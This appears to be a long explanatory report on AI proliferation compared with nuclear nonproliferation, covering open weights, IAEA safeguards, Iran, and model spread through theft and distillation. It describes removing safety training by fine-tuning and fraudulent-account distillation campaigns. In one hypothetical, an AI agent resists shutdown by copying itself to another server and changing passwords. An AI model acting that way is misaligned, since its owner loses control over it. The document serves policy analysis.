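# The Spread of Unaligned AI Compared with Nuclear Proliferation, and What Controlling It Would Take

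## What is proliferation of unaligned AI, and why is it compared with nuclear weapons?

Unaligned AI is AI that does not reliably act as people intend, and its proliferation is its spread to more individuals, companies and states. The term "proliferation" comes from nuclear policy, where it means the spread of nuclear weapons to countries that do not have them. Governments limit that spread mainly through a treaty and an inspecting body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Since 2023, several AI company leaders, politicians and scholars have argued that AI needs a similar system. Critics reply that the two technologies have too little in common, partly because a bomb needs material that is very hard to make, while an AI model is a file that can be copied.

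### Weights, services and personal models

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very long chain of arithmetic carried out by a fairly short program. The program multiplies the text it receives by billions of numbers called weights, and differences in these weights make one model good at chemistry and another useless at it. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Before training, the weights are random. During training, a computer feeds the program a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The developer then trains the model further on examples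 of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. The finished weights store the results of both stages of training.

A leading model is expensive to train but can be copied for almost nothing. A model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 16-gigabyte file, which fits on a memory stick. Other models are far bigger. Among the ten most downloaded text-generating models in mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found that some were about 400 times the size of others.

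Most people who use AI have no access to the model's weights. They type a request into a website or an app, the model processes it on the company's computers, and only the answer comes back. This arrangement lets the company guard against harm by filtering requests and answers, watching for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and closing accounts. If the model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the company can correct or withdraw it for every user at once. These measures, together with the training in refusals, are the model safeguards.

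Someone who holds the weights, by contrast, can run the model on a machine they control, with no company watching and no filters unless they install some. They can also change the weights by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples they choose. According to Özcan and colleagues, this takes minimal cost and effort and can undo the safeguards that the developer trained in. Once the weights are public, the developer can't take them back, because anyone can copy them and pass them on indefinitely.

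An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call these models "open source", but that is usually inaccurate, since developers tend to keep the training data and much of the code private. An outsider with only the weights could not rebuild the model from scratch but can still run and alter it, which is what matters for harm. Licences do little to prevent this. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work even though the licence terms prohibited it.

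A personal model is one that an individual can run and alter on hardware they own or rent. Most start as open-weight downloads, though a stolen model would count too. The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most individuals can afford. A cloud company could in principle question a customer who rents its computers or cut off their access, but a person with a capable machine at home doesn't depend on such a company.

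### Three meanings of "unaligned"

An AI model is aligned if it reliably acts as people intend. This definition is ambiguous because the model's developer, its user and bystanders may want quite different things from it. Partly for this reason, writers use "unaligned" for three situations that have little in common beyond the possibility of a bad outcome.

In the first, a model's safeguards are missing or someone has removed them. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malicious software and then publishes the weights. A criminal downloads them, fine-tunes the model on a few hundred examples of compliant answers, and asks it for a program that will lock a hospital's computers. Only the criminal intends harm. This is misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system.

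Users can also remove a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose weakened its safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect the damage. So a firm that adapts a model to its own paperwork may unknowingly pass on a copy that will help someone poison people.

In the second situation, which is also misuse, somebody trains a model for a harmful purpose from the start. A fraud ring might train one on thousands of successful scam conversations so that it wins the trust of lonely strangers and talks them out of their savings. The ring doesn't need to remove any safeguards because it never added them. The model may do exactly what its makers want, in which case it is unaligned only from the standpoint of the victims and the wider public.

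The third is a model that pursues aims nobody gave it. For example, a small business might put an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions, in charge of keeping its website online. The owner is honest and the instructions are harmless, but during training the model has learned to treat every interruption as something to prevent. When the owner tries to switch it off for maintenance, it copies itself to another server and changes the passwords. If a call to the hosting company ends the episode, it was a malfunction rather than loss of control, which means harm from an AI system that pursues aims nobody gave it and that people cannot stop.

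The causes differ, so the remedies do too. Checking customers' identities might keep the hospital attacker off a company's service, but it would not help the website owner, who would pass any check. Better alignment methods could protect the website owner but would not stop the fraud ring, which decides what its model learns. If anything, a model that follows its holder's wishes more faithfully is more useful for fraud. Refusals that survive fine-tuning would hinder the hospital attacker, but a model that refuses every request for malicious software could still resist being switched off.

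Secrecy has a similar gap. If a company never publishes its model's weights and keeps thieves out, the hospital attacker has no copy to alter, but the company's own model may still have unintended aims. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that the risks will come from the major companies' more powerful private models as well as from open ones.

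These situations can also overlap. A person might deliberately set a model on a destructive task and then find that they cannot stop it, so misuse leads to loss of control. A proposal to stop "the spread of unaligned AI" therefore needs to specify which kind it means.

### How the comparison arose

The best-known version of the nuclear comparison appeared on 22 May 2023 in *Governance of superintelligence*, a short statement by three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even human-level AI, and wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency) for efforts to build it. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the processing power used to train or run a model), would come under an international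 authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed a model and how securely it had to guard it. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make the scheme workable. Companies could start voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

The statement had little to do with spread. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. They also doubted that anyone could prevent superintelligence altogether, because the cost of building it was falling each year and the number of builders was rising. They thought stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Their agency was meant to supervise a few very large projects, which is much easier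 than keeping a technology out of everyone else's hands.

Other signatories and speakers soon made the same comparison. Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement that the risk of human extinction from AI should be taken as seriously as nuclear war (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis was more tentative. In an interview with the Guardian that October, quoted at length in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, he wanted to begin with a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports on the state of research. This would be followed by an international laboratory for AI safety, similar to CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The last step was an equivalent of the IAEA that "actually audits these things", which he qualified with "maybe" and "one day". He added that none of these analogies applied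 directly to AI, but that existing institutions offered valuable lessons.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again said the world may need something like the IAEA, this time stressing that such a body must respond quickly to changing circumstances, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). In the same speech, he warned that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". It is unclear how well these two aims fit together, since the nuclear order depends on a few states keeping weapons that the rest give up. By the autumn, a candidate for UN secretary-general was also calling for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

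Hassabis, meanwhile, had moved to a different approach. His July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American standards body resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, they could deploy a model in the United States only if it had passed the body's tests. The rules could cover all frontier models, meaning the most capable at a given time, whether open or closed and whatever their country of origin. Less capable models would be exempt.

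By then, proliferation was a large part of the worry. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months the abilities behind current AI-driven cyber risks, along with far graver biological and nuclear threats, could be present in open models beyond any government's control. The exemption doesn't address this concern well, because the body would regularly update its benchmarks to keep pace with the field. If the standard for exemption rises as the best models improve, a model with the dangerous abilities of 2026 could be exempt when released in 2028. The compute threshold in the OpenAI statement has a milder form of this problem, because it would cover fewer models of a given ability as developers learn to build them with less compute.

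### What scholars have used the comparison for

Academics took an interest in the comparison well before the companies made their proposals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They date back at least to Katja Grace's 2015 study of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who tried to avert nuclear catastrophe before the bomb existed.

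Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles and reports that paired AI with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation". A work qualified if its main purpose was to offer insight into AI risks or governance and it explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, which Hatz defined broadly to include Cold War arms races and deterrence theory. Hatz then checked the reference lists of qualifying works. Hatz excluded works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations for AI, and works that only proposed applying existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

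Under those rules, a short article that rejects the comparison and recommends nothing would not qualify, so the collection behind the figure of 43 probably leans towards people who find the comparison useful. Hatz cites critics of the comparison separately, and argues that the analogy can be instructive even where the technologies differ.

The works fall into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a powerful technology, roughly from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after the war. Toby Ord, for instance, concluded from Soviet spying on the American bomb project that secrecy gives developers little extra time, so they should not put off safety research until just before they succeed. The second area is international security and strategy, which covers races between rival powers, deterrence, and ways of denying dangerous technology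 to hostile groups. Several proposals in this area treat advanced computer chips as a counterpart to the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb.

The third area is international institutions and agreements, including the many proposals for an "IAEA for AI" and the problem of checking whether states keep their promises. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, modelled on the rules for nuclear power stations rather than weapons. Those rules include a requirement that operators show in advance that risks stay below a set level, and laws on who pays after an accident.

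So "the nuclear analogy" is several comparisons, and a person can accept the one with power stations while rejecting the one with bombs. The spread of AI models belongs mostly to the second and third areas, where the proposals would require the most from governments. Whether governments need to go that far depends on whether anyone can keep AI models from causing harm once many people have them and, if not, on what it would take to stop them from spreading.

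## How does nuclear non-proliferation work, and how well has it worked?

Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons focus on plutonium and highly enriched uranium, because every bomb needs kilograms of one or the other. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and bomb makers want roughly 90%. Raising that share (enrichment) usually takes long rows of fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium forms in the fuel of nuclear reactors, and extracting it (reprocessing) takes a heavily shielded chemical plant. Enrichment and reprocessing plants also have peaceful uses. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and the same centrifuges can enrich it to 90%.

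### The 1946 plan for international ownership

The first serious plan for dealing with this problem was more drastic than anything in force today. It came in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a US State Department committee under Dean Acheson published in March 1946. David Lilienthal chaired the panel of consultants that wrote it, whose members included Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the wartime bomb laboratory. The report argued that inspectors could not reliably police atomic industries that belonged to individual countries. It proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself, leaving countries with safer work such as research. Any enrichment plant owned by a country would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to guess what its owner meant to do with it.

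Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added harsher terms. No country could use its Security Council veto to shield a violator from punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban the weapons first and set up controls later, and he insisted on keeping the veto. The talks stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

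The Baruch Plan would have stopped the Soviet programme while the Americans kept their weapons for an unspecified time, so it's easy to see why Moscow refused. Better terms might not have helped, though. In a 2023 essay for *Asterisk* magazine, Carl Robichaud argues that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. He cites Gromyko's later recollection that Stalin would never have given up building one.

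By the mid-1960s both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, and neither wanted many more countries to have nuclear weapons. The treaty they negotiated left uranium mines and nuclear plants under national control and kept the Security Council veto. It also required most of the immediate sacrifice from countries without the bomb. These concessions made agreement possible but also led to many of the treaty's later weaknesses.

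### The treaty's bargain

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967. These five agree not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, and the other members agree not to acquire them and to accept inspection. In return, the other members get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, with no deadline, that the nuclear powers will "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament.

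Many important countries stayed out at first. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have. In 1995, the members made the treaty permanent. It now has 191 parties according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal.

Two of the treaty's clauses can help a government that is determined to build a weapon. One allows members to enrich uranium and reprocess plutonium for peaceful purposes, so a member can come within what Robichaud calls "a screw's turn" of a weapon without breaking the rules. The other allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

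### What inspectors measure

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks whether members keep their side of the bargain. Each non-nuclear member signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. IAEA safeguards start with bookkeeping. The operator of a plant records what comes in and what goes out, and inspectors compare the records with a physical stocktake:

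*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If the stocktake finds 108 kg, the other 2 kg might be stuck in the pipes, the measurements might be slightly wrong, or somebody might have taken it.

Inspectors weigh containers of nuclear material, send samples to laboratories and check the contents with radiation detectors. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements around it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists some of the ways an operator might hide missing material, such as exaggerating the plant's losses, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrowing material from another site until the inspectors leave.

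The IAEA also has to decide how much missing material matters. It uses a unit called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% or 42 kg enriched to 60%. Below 20% enrichment, the threshold rises to 75 kg of uranium-235.

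These amounts allow for waste during manufacturing, so they are larger than the minimum needed for an explosion. Some critics think they are much too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* refers to an earlier proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and about 3 kg of uranium-235. If the critics are right, a plant could lose enough material for several bombs before the loss reached the amount that inspections are designed to detect.

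Inspectors also need to notice in time. The IAEA estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming it had already made and tested everything else.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
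| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 3–12 months |

Inspectors need to check material more often the more easily it can be used in a weapon. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. The usual goals are three months for plutonium in used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Metal can be made into weapon parts in less than a month, so even an inspection that detects the diversion on time might come after the parts were finished.

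Large plants are also harder to monitor, because even a small percentage error in measurement can amount to a lot of material. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such a plant depend heavily on cameras, seals and frequent checks, since the annual accounts can't rule out that some plutonium has been diverted.

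This bookkeeping covers only material that a country has declared. After inspectors found a secret programme in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, whose standard text dates from 1997. A country that accepts it reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 countries have accepted it.

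Even with the protocol, establishing that a country has nothing hidden takes a long time. The European Union (2026) noted that the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in 75 countries was in peaceful use, and was still evaluating the evidence for 63 others with both agreements in force. The inspection system is still quite large. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

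### Export controls, sanctions and force

Inspection works alongside restrictions on trade. Under the NPT, members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear countries only if IAEA safeguards apply to the material involved. A group of exporters led by the Swiss official Claude Zangger began meeting in 1971 and drew up a "trigger list" of the items this rule covers. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set stricter guidelines.

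The group later added a second list, which covers dual-use goods such as precision machine tools that have ordinary industrial uses but would also help someone build a bomb. The guidelines are voluntary, and each government has to enforce them through its own customs officers and courts.

If the IAEA's 35-member board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, the agency's statute requires the board to report this to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, as it has on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. But any of its five permanent members, which are also the treaty's recognised nuclear powers, can veto a resolution, so a country on good terms with one of them may escape punishment.

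Some governments have used force without waiting for the UN Security Council. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Iraq secretly turned to uranium enrichment after the strike, while Syria's programme appears to have ended.

### Why there are nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today, nine countries have them: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs but later dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

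The forecasts were more reasonable than this suggests. Kennedy relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. According to Robichaud, it named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973. China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually did, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not. Technical ability also spread much as expected. Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some capacity to build a bomb as a hedge. The mistake was to assume that countries able to build a bomb would do so.

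People disagree about how much of their restraint is due to the treaty. Robichaud gives it part of the credit, along with security guarantees from allies, export controls and the threat of punishment. He thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, which the treaty helped to establish, may matter even more. A government that doesn't want the bomb still has to worry that its neighbours might build one. If they all join the treaty and accept inspection, each has less reason to start a programme just in case.

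Sceptics reply that the governments most willing to sign were those with no interest in a bomb, and that the treaty's long membership list therefore mostly reflects decisions countries had already made. Sweden's programme had lost support by the 1960s, partly because of its cost. Argentina and Brazil wound down their rival programmes around 1990, years before either joined the treaty, as civilian governments replaced military ones and relations between the two countries improved. South Africa also gave up its bombs before joining.

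The evidence that alliances limit proliferation is stronger still. The United States made South Korea and Taiwan, two treaty members that depended on it for protection, stop secret weapons programmes. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while it was secretly working towards a bomb. It dropped a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant only after the United States threatened the two countries' security and economic ties. Taiwan shut down a research reactor under American pressure in 1988.

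The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these effects statistically in 2016. Even after allowing for differences in what countries wanted beforehand, they found that treaty members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But the effects are hard to separate cleanly, because American officials often applied pressure through the treaty. Joining it turned a private assurance to Washington into a public commitment that inspectors could check. Most plausibly, the treaty made restraint easier to verify and harder to abandon, while allies and domestic politics did more to produce restraint in the countries that were seriously tempted.

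### Iraq, the Khan network and North Korea

Iraq had belonged to the treaty since its early years, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha. Their job was limited to checking the material that Iraq had declared. They did this correctly and found the material in order, but missed the work on uranium enrichment that Iraqi scientists were doing in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites. One of the scientists' methods used large electromagnets, a technique from the Manhattan Project that most experts considered obsolete. The full extent of the programme became known only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers.

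Abdul Qadeer Khan's network exposed a weakness in export controls. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan. After helping Pakistan enrich uranium, he sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea through middlemen in several countries. Some parts came from a factory in Malaysia, where the authorities had little reason to suspect them. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December.

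Robichaud thinks the controls held up surprisingly well even against Khan's network, which seems a little generous. Libya did fail to build a working enrichment plant despite having the designs and a great deal of money, which suggests that know-how and manufacturing were real obstacles. But Iran based its first centrifuges on the designs it had bought, and from these it developed the programme that inspectors are still trying to account for.

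Inspectors found a problem in North Korea more than a decade before it tested a bomb, but other governments could not agree on anything that would stop the programme. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. Their samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had separated. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the decision and agreed in 1994 to freeze its main nuclear site in exchange for fuel and reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused it of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions followed but didn't reverse the programme.

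### Iran since the 2025 strikes

Iran stayed in the NPT while enriching uranium far beyond the needs of its power station. By June 2025, it had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). If all of it were at 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or just over ten significant quantities. The IAEA estimates that uranium in the chemical form Iran held would take one to three weeks to convert into bomb parts, once it was suitable for the bomb's design.

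On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo to restart inspections, but Iran declared it void in November.

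The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also stopped the IAEA from keeping count of Iran's enriched uranium. Before the attacks, the agency had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. A year later, it could not say how much remained or where it was. Satellite images showed regular traffic at a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of the material, but inspectors could not go inside. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. The IAEA managed only one inspection at Iran's declared facilities in the period before its report, at the Bushehr power station that June. Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence how far the bombing set back a possible weapon, because inspectors lack the access they would need to measure it.

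The diplomatic response was also slow. UN sanctions suspended under a 2015 agreement came back into force in September 2025, at the request of Britain, France and Germany. But the IAEA board kept postponing reporting Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States and the three European governments argued that waiting had not improved Iran's cooperation. On 9 September 2026, the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran. Russia and China voted against. Both have a veto on the Security Council, so it is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

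Iran's ambassador called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Iran's president said the country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. By November, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Seventeen months had passed since a check that the IAEA aims to make monthly. The IAEA did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

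### The condition of the regime in 2026

The disarmament side of the bargain is also going badly. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia proposed that both sides keep to the old limits for another year, and Russia and China later criticised the United States for not pursuing a new agreement. American officials wanted talks that included China, which is expanding its forces. China refused, arguing that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to pass its responsibilities to others.

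The NPT's members review the treaty every five years. Their 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the final draft had shrunk from 13 pages to eight. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek a nuclear weapon. Iran rejected that sentence and objected to the removal of a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. Despite their quarrels, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. Many countries without nuclear weapons were unhappy with what was left.

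The conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The failure did not change members' legal obligations, which come from the treaty itself. Delegates from across the membership still expressed support for the treaty, and the next review is due in 2031.

An Iranian withdrawal from the treaty would do more immediate damage. In September 2025, Iran's president said the country would stay in, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). By November 2026, members of parliament were debating whether to leave, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Iran would need to give only three months' notice. Its safeguards agreement would end when it left, and the IAEA would lose its main legal right to look for the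 missing uranium.

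## How do powerful AI models spread, and how fast?

Inspectors can look for missing uranium at a plant, but a stocktake wouldn't reveal that someone had copied an AI model, because the original stays in place. Powerful models can also spread in other ways. A developer may publish a model's weights, and a rival may train an imitation on its answers or build something comparable independently. A model might also copy itself to other machines.

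### Publication

The simplest way to spread a model is to publish its weights. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and anyone with enough hardware could download it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, judged it the most capable at hacking of the open-weight models it had tested by then.

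The main limit on the spread of open-weight models is whether developers want to publish them. Companies that have spent heavily on a model often prefer to charge for access, and some worry about misuse. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on cyber tasks in its running list of research, *Open-weight models*. Any delay from the staged release therefore lasted two months at most.

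Governments have done little to restrict the publication of open models. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but it reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over Chinese open models that relied on stolen intellectual property. Sanctions might discourage future releases, but they wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

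### Theft

A thief can steal a model the day its training ends, even if the developer never meant to publish it. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion weights, which at two bytes each would take up 3.6 terabytes and fit on one portable hard drive.

In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on 4chan. But LLaMA was a research model that many outsiders already held, and there is little public evidence that anyone has stolen a closed frontier model. In the best-known criminal case, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Those secrets concerned Google's chips and data centres rather than a model's weights.

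In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood argued that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods against American developers, and that this escalation would logically end in heavy involvement by China's security services. His forecast is reasonable given how much a frontier model is worth. The main obstacle to theft is the developers' own security. A thief would also need a server full of specialised chips to run the model, which a government could get much more easily than a lone criminal.

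### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher thousands or millions of questions, keeps the best answers, and adjusts the student's weights until it tends to answer the same way. The developer needs only an account that gives access to the teacher's answers and never sees its weights.

In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They ended up with 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including this paper, found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. AsiaOne published the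 review as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers who spread the traffic over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the suspect requests with those of unrelated customers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, so that a student model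 could learn the method as well as the answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

By April the American government was also accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, Axios reported. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since late 2024 (Caixin Global, 2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. In July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had declined to confirm that Moonshot distilled its Kimi K3 model from OpenAI's (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty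 Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports. They have a point that distillation is common. When Elon Musk was asked in a California court whether the AI company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train its own, he answered "Partly" and called it a general practice in the industry, according to DSHR's Blog (2026).

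It is harder to establish how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The amount of copied text supports the second view, at least for general ability. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. A student model still has to learn language and general knowledge from that much larger body of text, which takes many chips. However, 10,750 examples were enough for a useful improvement in Shanghai, so a modest amount of copied material might teach a capable student model a particular skill, such as operating software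 tools. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on such skills.

Companies can close suspicious accounts, but a developer can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. This is much harder to police than direct campaigns, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Anthropic warns that a student model is unlikely to inherit its teacher's safeguards. If the student's developer then publishes the weights, anyone can download the copied ability for free, without the original company's filters.

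### Independent training

A developer with enough chips, data and skilled staff can build a powerful model without using anyone else's. The strongest evidence for this is how consistently Chinese developers have followed American ones. Since 2023, every frontier model has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI.

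Chips seem to be the tightest limit on the spread of powerful models. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek tried and failed to train its V4 model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, then went back to American chips from Nvidia, which significantly delayed the release. A Chinese blogger also blamed shortages of computing power and cash for V4's being limited to text. DeepSeek still said V4 was only three to six months behind the frontier.

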